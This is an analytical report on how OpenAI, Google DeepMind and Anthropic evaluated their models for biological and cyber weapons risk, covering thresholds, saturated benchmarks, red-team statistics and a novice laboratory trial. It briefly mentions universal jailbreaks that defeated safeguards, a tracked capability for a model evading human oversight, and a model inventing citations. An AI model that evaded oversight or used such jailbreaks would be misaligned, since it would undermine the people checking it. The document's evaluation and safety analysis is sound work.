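In 2025 OpenAI did not say what evidence would lead it to remove the High label, and it does not appear to have removed the label from any model since. In May 2026 it extended the High treatment to one of its fast "Instant" models for the first time (*GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, 2026).

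### Praise and criticism

Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the decision, saying that it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT agent without comprehensive safeguards (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*). He accepted that the company couldn't say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause biological harm, but he called the risk "very real" and said that an unprotected version could give advice close to a specialist's.

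The seven experts' ratings support Barak's claim about the advice, but they don't show that a novice could act on it. His conclusion doesn't require that, because a modest chance of a very severe harm can justify safeguards. His argument is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's treatment of o3, which had similar scores but wasn't designated High.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, praised OpenAI for acting before it had definitive evidence. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran called this the kind of precaution that new technologies need and also commended the extensive outside testing. During this testing, according to the system card, the UK's AI Security Institute found seven universal jailbreaks, each able to defeat the protections across many requests, and OpenAI patched them all before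 release.

Teran also wrote that the real test would be how the safeguards performed in practice. A year later, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* provided some evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best performers refused more than 90%. It also answered 99% of harmless prompts, so OpenAI had kept false alarms low but let more risky requests through.

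The most detailed criticism came from *ChatGPT Agent*, a post on ailabwatch, a blog that tracks AI companies' safety claims. The blog agreed that the model might be dangerous but thought the same was true of o3, which had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI had never explained why o3 was safe. The blog also found it very unclear what result OpenAI would consider concerning. This is a fair reading of the July card, in which OpenAI compares models with human experts but never says which comparison would put a model at High.

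ailabwatch was also right about security. OpenAI's framework requires stronger protection against theft at High, but the company covered the subject in little more than a paragraph. It listed measures such as access control and monitoring without saying whether they met its own High standard, and outsiders have no practical way to check. Even so, the blog rated OpenAI's work overall as similar in quality to that of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and better than that of every other AI company.

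### From "treat as" to "meets"

OpenAI's wording became firmer in 2026, though not consistently. In the introduction to the GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card, OpenAI wrote that the model's test results "met our threshold for High capability", but later in the card only that it was "treating" the launch as High. A month later, in July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) used "treating" again.

In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI determined that Astra "reaches" High in biology, but then concluded that such models should be "precautionarily treated as High". It added that laboratory uplift studies might still change this conclusion.

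By then OpenAI had set a pass mark for each test based on human experts' scores, which partly answers the complaint that nobody knew what result would be concerning. Astra beat three of the four marks, but only after OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, to avoid underestimating the model.

| Test | Mark for High | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
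| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Without that adjustment, Astra would have passed only two. OpenAI also thought the tacit-knowledge test and the test on unpublished procedures might be saturated, and was considering retiring both.

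According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), a later release, GPT-Rosalind-6, has the same weights as Astra but refuses fewer questions. Without counting refusals as correct, it scored 78.3% on the tacit-knowledge test, or 47 of the 60 questions, one short of the mark (author's calculation). With refusals counted as correct, it scored 85%, compared with Astra's 90%. The same underlying model can therefore pass or fail this test depending on how OpenAI counts refusals. OpenAI kept the High classification and noted that its tests did not fully examine a model's ability to cause biological harm.

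OpenAI made its firmest statement so far in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the card's finding that both new models "meet" the High threshold in biology, with no mention of precaution. The post also reports that the models did slightly worse than before on the High-level biology tests, so better scores can't explain the stronger verb. "Meet" may just be shorthand, since OpenAI uses it in a sentence that also covers cybersecurity.

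The evidence of danger grew between 2025 and 2026, but it mainly concerned users who already had training. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than any human expert on each of its knowledge tests and gave experts meaningful help, although the experts still had to supply judgement. Some of the newest tests come closer to laboratory work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one that measures how much of a laboratory procedure the model can carry out alone, but the laboratory is simulated and the organisms are harmless. OpenAI has not published a study in which novices using one of its models succeeded at the practical work that the High threshold describes.

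## Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and its successors: an alert that can sound without a finding

On 1 August 2025, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, Google DeepMind published a safety assessment of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that works on several lines of reasoning at once. The company could not tell whether the model had reached the danger level it had set for biological and similar weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI had recently faced the same uncertainty, but Google DeepMind's framework had a formal stage for it, called the alert threshold.

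### What the company must do at an alert

Google DeepMind uses "early warning evaluations" to check whether a model has reached the alert threshold for a Critical Capability Level (CCL). Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) calls the gap between the alert threshold and the CCL a "safety buffer". If a model is below the threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular tests will reach the CCL. Testing against the alert threshold therefore works like a rule-out evaluation whose result holds only until the next tests.

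The response plan that follows an alert usually centres on safeguards, according to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026). However, if the company considers the risk acceptable and the model still "distant" from the CCL, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. That is sensible if the threshold was too low, but it also lets the company end an alert by raising the threshold. The framework sets no deadline for deciding whether the model has reached the CCL.

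Before a model that reaches a CCL can be released, an internal body has to approve its safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A model can also fall between the two stages. If Google DeepMind can't rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it labels the model that way and applies safeguards accordingly.

### Deep Think in August 2025

Deep Think was in that in-between position for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the model scored higher than every earlier Gemini model on three sets of multiple-choice questions, which test knowledge the company considers necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. Specialists also graded longer answers, which were often more detailed than before. Some were potentially usable, but they didn't reliably get a user through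 all the hardest steps.

Google DeepMind had said nearly the same about Gemini 2.5 Pro's longer answers, according to the AI Agent Index, but that model had not reached the CBRN alert. Deep Think reached it mainly because of an expert red-teaming exercise. Eight internal and seven external experts worked through attack scenarios and estimated how much the model would improve an attacker's chances. They disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model, but estimated that the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. The company had added this exercise for Deep Think, so the alert may partly reflect closer testing rather than a more dangerous model. It did not publish the experts' numerical estimates.

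It remained unclear whether help with some stages would get an attacker through the whole process. Outside testers found errors that only an expert would notice, which would be a serious obstacle for a novice. The company also pointed out that a real attacker needs restricted materials and specialised skills.

Google DeepMind released the model anyway, with safeguards. It added measures to block dangerous answers, limited how much each person could use the model, and had specialists review conversations that an automated system flagged. It could also disable abusers' accounts. An internal council reviewed a safety case before launch. Google DeepMind did not have to change its security against theft, because it already met the level the framework recommended for this CCL.

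In cybersecurity, Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached the alert threshold. At that time, a model reached the CCL if it could cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. Deep Think solved all 13 medium challenges in a set of autonomous hacking tasks but only 3 of the 13 hard ones. On a second set, which tests the key skills for an attack, it solved 4 of 12 hard challenges. Google DeepMind concluded that the model was below the CCL because it failed most of the challenges that resembled real attacks.

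### The findings from model to model

| Model | Domain | Alert reached? | CCL reached? | Evidence given | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | CBRN | Yes | Undecided | Experts saw substantial uplift in some stages | New safeguards and a safety case |
| | Cyber | Yes, as with 2.5 Pro | No | 4 of 12 hard key-skills challenges | Safeguards and more frequent tests |
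| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | CBRN | No | No | Mostly saved time; answers lacked detail | Safeguards kept |
| | Cyber | Yes | No | 11 of 12 hard challenges; 0 of 13 on a new set | Safeguards kept |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | CBRN | No | No | Accurate, but incomplete at critical stages | Safeguards kept |
| | Cyber | Yes | No | Better than 3 Pro; no scores | Extra tests; safeguards kept |
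| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | Biology | "Approaching" the CCL not ruled out | Not established | Significant step up from earlier models | New safeguards |
| | Cyber | "Approaching" the CCL not ruled out | Not established | Significant step up from earlier models | New safeguards; first release to vetted defenders |

### A cyber alert that stayed on

By November 2025 Google DeepMind could no longer argue that its model failed most of the hard challenges. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12. The company had prepared a harder set of 13 challenges with an outside partner. Each simulates a whole attack, in which the model has to find a weakness, exploit it, explore the network and break in further. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Google DeepMind called these results preliminary but wrote that they "confirm" the model was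 below the CCL.

The company had good reason to introduce a harder test, since most of the old challenges covered a single step and a model could now do nearly all of them. But failing the new test is weak evidence that a model is below this CCL, which concerns how much a model helps human attackers. A model that can't carry out an attack alone might still do most of the work for a skilled criminal who takes over when it gets stuck. Similarly, the company had said in the Deep Think card that its autonomous hacking tasks could not rule out the same CCL, because a model might help people with phases the tasks didn't cover.

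The new result also leaves out partial progress. A model that completed three of four stages every time would score zero, the same as a model that completed none. The set is also small. If its 13 challenges were a random sample of realistic attacks, a model that could complete a fifth of all such attacks would still fail all 13 about one time in 20 (author's calculation). The new set is closer to a rule-in evaluation than to the rule-out evaluation the company needed.

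Google DeepMind had other evidence. Its security experts reviewed the results, and outside testers also found that Gemini 3 Pro did worse on hard tasks. The company had studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years and asked experts how much each phase cost and how much of it AI could automate. It did not publish an estimate of how much Gemini 3 Pro would have saved those attackers, though such an estimate would address the CCL much more directly than the zero out of 13.

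The old challenges are better for detecting a new ability early than for measuring progress. Google DeepMind counts a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds, and it gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts. With that many attempts, a model that succeeds only 1% of the time would have a 53% chance of being credited with a solution (author's calculation). Gemini 3 Pro also had more tools than earlier models, and the company acknowledged that the scores were not strictly comparable.

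The definition of the CCL had also changed. In September, between the Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro assessments, Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 3 of its framework, which dropped the factor of ten. A model now reaches the cyber CCL if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". This definition may be closer to what people worry about, but it is harder for an outsider to check.

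In February 2026 Google DeepMind reported in its model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro that the model was better at cyber tasks than its predecessor and had reached the alert threshold, but not the CCL. The company gave no scores for the cyber tasks, so readers could not see whether the model had solved any of the 13 new challenges. It did give precise results for AI research in the same card, including that the model had cut a script's running time from 300 seconds to 47. Gemini 3.1 Pro was at least the fourth model in eleven months to reach the cyber alert threshold without, in the company's judgement, reaching the CCL.

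### A CBRN alert that went away

Google DeepMind settled the question about Deep Think in the Gemini 3 Pro report, writing that further analysis had "confirmed that the CCL was not met" for CBRN weapons. But it gave this conclusion in one sentence, without the analysis, so outsiders can't tell what resolved the doubt. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published such a conclusion about the models they had treated as dangerous that summer.

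Gemini 3 Pro didn't reach even the CBRN alert threshold, although it did significantly better than Deep Think on a set of questions about laboratory work and about as well on virology. It fell short partly because the threshold had moved. Google DeepMind wrote that the new framework was "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm", and its CBRN level now depends on the extra harm expected in specific scenarios.

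New evidence also supports the lower rating. Red-teamers found that Gemini 3 Pro gave attackers with few or moderate resources minimal help beyond what they could get from the web, and that it helped mostly by saving time. External testers thought the model might sometimes hinder people with less technical training. The company also considered early results from a laboratory trial with novices that included Gemini 2.5 Pro. But nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change in rating came from this evidence and how much from the new definition. Google DeepMind could have separated the two effects by publishing a new rating of Deep Think under the revised framework.

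The company kept its CBRN safeguards even though the alert no longer applied. This turned out to be prudent, because it had described Gemini 3 Pro's information as "occasionally actionable" but called Gemini 3.1 Pro's "highly accurate and actionable". The newer model stayed below the alert threshold because its instructions for critical stages were still not novel or complete enough.

### Gemini 4 Argon

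Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. Google DeepMind could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was "approaching" the CCLs for cyberattacks and for biological weapons, according to the executive summary of the company's safety report, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

It is hard to say where this wording falls on the company's own scale. A model that reaches an alert threshold may already be approaching a CCL. Read literally, "cannot rule out approaching" is a weaker claim about cyber risk than the company made about Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had definitely reached the alert threshold. But the same summary describes a significant step up in capability, and thezvi took the finding to mean that Argon had potentially crossed important thresholds.

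The summary uses the same wording about a third level, which concerns a model's ability to understand its situation and evade human oversight. Until April 2026 this was an exploratory CCL. Version 3.1 of the framework kept the definition almost word for word but made it a Tracked Capability Level, a new category for significant rather than severe risks. The company had not previously set explicit criteria for accepting the risk at this level, but a model that reaches it must now have regular risk assessments. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the new category as a way to track some risks earlier.

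Google's response to Argon went further than its responses to the earlier alerts. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* reported that the company first gave the model only to vetted cybersecurity experts and took part in a voluntary US government process for access before release. Google planned to use early testers' feedback to strengthen the safeguards before a wider release, but had not set a date for it. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that the vetted defenders got a version without the usual guardrails.

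### Whether the alert makes a difference

The Deep Think case supports the favourable view of the two-stage design. Google DeepMind added safeguards before it knew whether they were needed, then investigated further and reached a conclusion.

The cyber record up to February 2026 looks more like a permanent alert. The first alert led to safeguards and more frequent testing. After that, the company mostly reported that the alert still applied and the safeguards remained in place, even as its models' skills improved considerably. Argon's restricted release was a real escalation, but the framework does not specifically require that step when a model reaches an alert, and other AI companies were already limiting access to their strongest models.

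The alert is supposed to warn that a model may reach the CCL before the next assessment, but by Google DeepMind's own account, no model reached it for almost a year. That doesn't necessarily mean the alert failed, since several models may pass through a wide buffer before one reaches the CCL. The buffer may have been wider than necessary, or the CCL may have become harder to reach when the company changed the CCL's definition and the test. Google DeepMind doesn't say what cyber score triggers the alert, so it is difficult to tell these explanations apart.

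Google has published much more over time, though not steadily. Fortune (2025) reported that Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, the first model to reach the cyber alert, without a safety report, and that an AI governance expert called the model card that followed "meager" and "worrisome". By November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) could describe Google's cyber tests by name and level of difficulty. The later assessment of Gemini 3.1 Pro took up only about two pages of its model card.

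Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is 217 pages long and has separate sections on outside testing and on how well the safeguards withstand attacks. thezvi welcomed the length but was frustrated that the report often gave scores without explaining enough to make their meaning clear. He also complained that Google switched between older models in its comparisons so that Argon always came out ahead.

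## When biology tests saturate: why failing was informative and passing is not

Most cheap biology tests, like the multiple-choice questions that Google DeepMind gave Deep Think, cover knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. In early 2023 leading models mostly scored below human experts on them, which was a good reason to think that the models couldn't do much harm. By mid-2025 models beat the experts on most of these tests, so developers no longer had that reassurance, though the scores didn't show that the models were dangerous.

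### Three common tests

In June 2025, Ho and Berg found that automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Three public sets were the most common.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from SecureBio, is a set of questions, many with images, about how to fix laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. SecureBio wrote the questions to require tacit knowledge and to have no answers on the internet. Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, even though they could go online and got questions only from their own specialties. In the version that Anthropic uses, a model gets credit for a question only if it chooses every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones.

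The research organisation FutureHouse built LAB-Bench to test whether a model would make a useful assistant for biology researchers, not whether it was dangerous. It covers everyday research tasks such as reading figures, understanding laboratory protocols and handling DNA sequences. In one part, the model has to find errors added to published protocols. Ho and Berg pointed out that a real attacker could just read the correct protocol.

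The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry, all about hazardous knowledge. Ho and Berg thought many of them read like science quiz questions, possibly because the set was meant to help researchers make models "unlearn" such knowledge.

Ho and Berg considered LAB-Bench and WMDP largely saturated, but not the VCT. A month earlier, Anthropic had called the VCT saturated because even Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten the human average. Ho and Berg judged saturation by how far scores were from perfect, while Anthropic judged it by whether the test could still rule out dangerous capability in a model.

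Later scores are consistent with both views. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 47.7% on the VCT in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% three months later. Both scores are more than twice the virologists' average but far from perfect, so the VCT can still rank models even though it can't rule any of them out as dangerous. On LAB-Bench, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 scored above the human level on questions about protocols (90.7%), sequences (85.2%) and DNA cloning (75.8%), but still below it on figures (69.2%).

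Ho and Berg concluded that a low score on such tests is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is "highly ambiguous".

### The arithmetic of a pass and a fail

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 out of every 1,000 models are dangerous, so a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before anyone tests it. Of the 100 dangerous models, 99 pass an easy biology test. If only 10% of the 900 harmless models pass, that is another 90.

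Of the 811 models that fail, only one is dangerous, so a fail lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 0.1%. Of the 189 that pass, 99 are dangerous, so a pass raises the chance to about 52%. Both results are informative at this stage, but only a fail comes close to settling whether a model is dangerous.

If the harmless models improve until 95% of them pass the same questions, 855 harmless models will pass along with the 99 dangerous ones. A pass then leaves the chance of danger at about 10%, where it was before the test. A fail would still be evidence that a model is harmless, but only 46 of the 1,000 models fail.

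The last row of the table adds a rule-in test, which is so hard that only half of the dangerous models and almost no harmless ones pass it.

| Test (all numbers invented) | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test, early models | 99% | 10% | 0.1% | 52% |
| Easy test, saturated | 99% | 95% | 2% | 10% |
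| Rule-in test | 50% | 1% | 5% | 85% |

A pass on the rule-in test is strong evidence of danger. A fail says much less, because half of the dangerous models fail too.

Nobody knows what percentage of dangerous models, or of harmless ones, would get high scores on these tests. To measure this, a developer would need a set of models already known to be dangerous or harmless, and no such set exists for biological weapons. Much of the disagreement over high scores is about how often a harmless model would get one.

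### Why a test for danger is harder to build

A rule-in test has to closely resemble the dangerous act, because a harmless model might pass a much easier one. This resemblance makes the test slow, expensive, secret or unsafe, and often several of these at once.

Anthropic can run automated tests on many snapshots of a model (versions saved during training), but trials with people take too long for that. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran its human trials and red-teaming on an earlier snapshot, then used the automated tests to check that the released model had similar abilities.

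Secrecy sometimes limits what developers can learn. In nuclear and radiological testing, the US National Nuclear Security Administration gives Anthropic only high-level results and guidance. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had a limited understanding of the state weapons programmes that ASL-4 concerned, partly because the relevant information is restricted.

A realistic test can also create the knowledge it is supposed to guard against. SecureBio's "creative biology" questions avoid this by asking how to engineer harmless organisms, but that makes them a weak proxy for the ability to design weapons. Anthropic expected that a model that did badly on the questions couldn't help design new weapons, but didn't know what score should count as a pass.

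*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how much work a more direct test takes. The researchers, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, recruited people with limited scientific training and asked them to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group had only a search engine, and a second had a model from the start. A third planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with it on the second. Separate panels of technical and operational experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

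The model-assisted plans sometimes got ratings equivalent to expert instruction, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material uplift over public tools only for radiological weapons. This is direct evidence that a model can produce expert-level output without providing uplift, which is the main reason to distrust a high quiz score. It doesn't prove that the model gave no uplift in biology, and the study measured only written plans.

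### What Anthropic dropped and what it relied on

Anthropic's tests for ASL-4 also began to saturate. Opus 4 had been clearly below the rule-out threshold on four of six computational biology tasks, but by February 2026 Opus 4.6 was above it on all six. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic left out tests that had saturated and could no longer rule danger in or out.

| Test | Change from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | Result for Opus 4.6 |
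|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench, four parts | Dropped from the weapons tests | None |
| Questions on biological weapons | Dropped | None |
| VCT | Kept | 48.3%, against 22.1% for experts |
| Long virology tasks | Kept | 0.79 and 0.90, against a rule-in mark of 0.80 |
| Getting past the screening of DNA orders | Kept | Below the mark |
| Six computational biology tasks | Kept | Above the rule-out mark on all six, up from three |
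| Creative biology questions | Kept | 60.3%, against 14% for biology PhDs |
| General bioinformatics | New test in place of the old one | Above human experts |
| Creative biology trial | Added | About twice the control group's score |
| Virology protocol trial | Kept, with a new mark | 6.6 critical failures out of 18, against a mark of 1.8 |

Anthropic wrote that its automated tests for the higher threshold were "largely saturated" and no longer helped rule out that the model had reached it. The company therefore relied mainly on the two human trials and expert red-teaming. Its automated tests of AI research ability were also mostly saturated.

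In the creative biology trial, 20 people with PhDs in molecular biology had up to 20 hours over three days to design new biological workflows. Anthropic had decided in advance that a worrying result would need both a significant difference between the groups with and without the model and some participants who fully succeeded. The group with the model scored about twice as high, but the graders did not broadly judge any plan likely to succeed.

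The virology trial asked PhD-level experts to write a detailed protocol for a difficult virus. In November, Anthropic treated an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures as an important warning sign. In February it lowered that threshold to 1.8, which made it harder for a model to reach. The change was reasonable, since even one critical failure would probably ruin a protocol. Opus 4.6's average of 6.6 failures missed both thresholds, but the change made the margin look much wider, at 4.8 failures instead of 2.1.

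People who used Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than those who used Opus 4.5, with 6.6 critical failures compared with 5.6. But the Opus 4.6 group had three days for the task and the Opus 4.5 group had four, so the extra day may explain the difference.

The red team of more than a dozen experts found Opus 4.6 useful for summarising research and producing ideas quickly, but it invented citations, sounded as confident about bad ideas as about good ones, and seldom offered anything new.

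These methods are closer to real weapons work than a quiz, but Anthropic was now using failure on hard tests as evidence of safety. In the invented example, failing the rule-in test lowers the chance of danger only from 10% to 5%. A state programme with a laboratory and many months might succeed where a few experts failed in three days. Anthropic said its verdict was less clear than it would have liked and that a clear rule-out might soon be "difficult or impossible".

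### Small steps from one model to the next

Once a test no longer has a useful pass mark, a developer can still check whether the new model is much better than the old one. If the old model was safe and the new one is about as capable, the new one is probably safe too. But small improvements can add up to a large one over several models, even if each model is about the same as the last. Anthropic warned of this "frog-boiling effect" when it compared Opus 4 with 3.7 Sonnet.

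Later scores on the creative biology questions support the warning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.41, Opus 4 0.45, Opus 4.1 0.488, Opus 4.5 0.524 and Opus 4.6 0.603. Each step is smaller than the ±0.08 margin Anthropic reported for Opus 4's score, but the total rise is 0.193, an increase of almost half in a year (author's calculations). Some of the rise may come from a change in reporting, because the cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 give the best score of any snapshot, while the Opus 4 card normally gives the released model's score.

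Comparison between models became more important after Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. In May, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. It wrote much the same about Claude Sonnet 5 in June, and in July it described Claude Opus 5 as "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5.

These comparisons are safer than the one between Opus 4 and 3.7 Sonnet. Each new model was no more capable than one Anthropic had already assessed, so small increases could not build up unnoticed. The conclusion is only as reliable as that earlier assessment. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi thought the reasoning made sense, provided that someone had checked whether a lower price and higher speed changed the conclusion.

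Comparing models by overall capability is also risky, because a model could match its predecessor by that measure and still be better at the one thing that matters for weapons. Anthropic has repeatedly found that some snapshots of the same model do better in biology and others in cybersecurity or autonomous work. This comparison also stops working as soon as a company trains a model stronger than any it has assessed.

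### How little a clean red-team result can prove

Red-teamers sometimes try hundreds of requests and get no harmful answer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that the strength of such a result as evidence depends mostly on how rare the harm is.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a fraction *p* of requests. The chance of seeing no harmful answers in *n* independent requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 520 requests, the size of one widely used test set, that chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.57%. A clean result therefore rules out, at the usual 95% confidence, a rate higher than about one in 174. It doesn't rule out a rate of one in 1,000, since a model with that rate would give no harmful answers in 520 requests 59% of the time.

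Kaur also asked how far a clean result should change someone's mind. If a model's harm rate is either one in 1,000, which is too high, or one in 2,000, which is acceptable, a clean result on 520 requests is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. Someone who had put the chance of the higher rate at 10% should lower it to about 8% (author's calculation).

The result is much stronger for common harms. If the rate is one in 100, then 299 clean requests keep the chance of wrongly clearing the model below 5%. At one in 10,000, it takes almost 30,000 clean requests. Real test sets need more because their authors often write many requests from the same template, and similar requests provide less information than independent ones.

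Kaur's mathematics is elementary, as the paper acknowledges, and the harm rates are assumptions. The formula also describes how often a model gives harmful answers, not whether it could help a weapon-maker at all. But for both questions, as in the example of the 1,000 models, a result is informative only if safe and unsafe models would produce it at different rates.

This is also why skilled red-teaming can provide more evidence than a huge list of requests. If a campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign is as informative as about 4,400 clean requests at the one-in-1,000 rate. If it would succeed equally often against both, its failure provides no evidence. To find out which is the case, a developer has to run the same campaign against a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur found that laboratories almost never report how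 often their methods succeed in such a check. An expert who asks a hundred questions, each based on the last answer, has run only one trial, so a dozen red-teamers provide roughly a dozen trials, not thousands.

### What a high score still shows

Saturated tests still provide some evidence. A few years ago, a sceptic could argue that language models lacked the biological knowledge to help anyone, or that they had textbook knowledge but couldn't troubleshoot an experiment. The first argument is now hard to defend, and the VCT scores seriously weaken the second.

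Ho and Berg gave the VCT more weight than the other two tests because its questions are hard and practical, and beating experts on them lends "special credibility" to the idea that models could help amateurs. But Ho and Berg remained sceptical of inferring uplift from multiple-choice questions alone.

The invented example can be changed to reflect this view. If only half of harmless models could beat expert virologists at troubleshooting, a pass would raise the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 18% (author's calculation), but most models that passed would still be harmless.

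There are good reasons not to put the figure much higher. Opus 4.6 got about half of the VCT questions wrong under the strict marking, and a novice would have trouble telling which half. Test questions also come with the relevant facts already selected, whereas someone in a laboratory must first notice that something has gone wrong and describe it accurately.

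## The 2025 laboratory trial and the limits of human uplift studies

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting hands-on biology in Cambridge, Massachusetts. About half of them had help from AI models. Active Site, a non-profit, ran the trial to find out whether novices could use a model to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. One of the organisers explained this aim in a post for METR (2026), a research group that measures AI capabilities.

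*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reported that people with large language models (LLMs) were no more likely to complete the main sequence of tasks than people with only the internet. But so few people in either group completed it that the trial couldn't rule out a substantial benefit.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

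People with more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods could not take part. Most participants were undergraduates, and about half came from biological fields. After everyone had four hours of training in how to use language models, the researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and later GPT-5, which came out during the trial.

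Over 39 four-hour sessions, the novices worked alone on five tasks that together modelled a viral reverse genetics workflow, a way of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose materials that could not combine into anything dangerous. They set a goal for each task but gave no instructions, and the novices had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The novices could try each task as often as they liked but couldn't ask anyone for help.

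The researchers registered their main outcome, completion of three "core" tasks, in advance. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. One funder, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body for AI companies and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over the design. The blind judging and advance registration would also have made it hard to bias the result.

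| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence completed | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Cell culture task completed | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Core sequence, pooled estimate | | | 1.32 (0.69–2.35) |
| A typical task, pooled estimate | | | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

A ratio of 1 means the AI models made no difference, and the interval gives the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well. The pooled estimates come from a statistical model that combines the results of all five tasks. Pooling makes the estimates less noisy, but the researchers chose this method after the trial, and it assumes that effects on different tasks are related.

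### Why "no uplift" and "some uplift" both fit

The case for no uplift is that, on the outcome the researchers had picked as most important, the group with models had one fewer success than the group without.

However, nine successes among 153 people are too few to conclude much from. The interval for that outcome is consistent with models cutting a novice's chances by three quarters or more than doubling them. With five successes in the control group, at least 13 people with models would have had to finish for the difference to be statistically significant, a success rate about 2.6 times the control group's (author's calculation).

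The evidence for some uplift comes from the other outcomes. People with access to models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, with the clearest difference in cell culture, which they also finished about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In the pooled analysis, the probability that models help with a typical task was 85.5%.

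Each of these findings is weaker than it looks. The cell culture result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), and it was one of four tasks tested this way. Even if models made no difference to any of the four, at least one result this good could occur by chance up to one time in five (author's calculation). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant (79.7% against 62.5%), but that comparison excludes people who dropped out, so it loses some of the protection against bias that random assignment gives.

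The results at the 21 steps also depend on each other, because anyone who reaches a late step has already completed the earlier ones. If models only helped people get started, that advantage would still show up at several later steps. The one exception was the final step of a core task, where an advantage matters most.

Active Site's summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, mentions "a positive trend", while the paper concludes that models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures. Both descriptions are fair. The models of mid-2025 probably helped novices a little with ordinary laboratory work, and a very large gain on a typical task is unlikely. The effect on the full sequence is still largely unknown.

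### How many people the trial needed

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power. From pilot work, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish the core sequence, a gap that would require about 75 people in each group. Outside experts and skilled forecasters expected 12% and 27% for the same groups. Both sets of estimates greatly overstated how many novices would finish.

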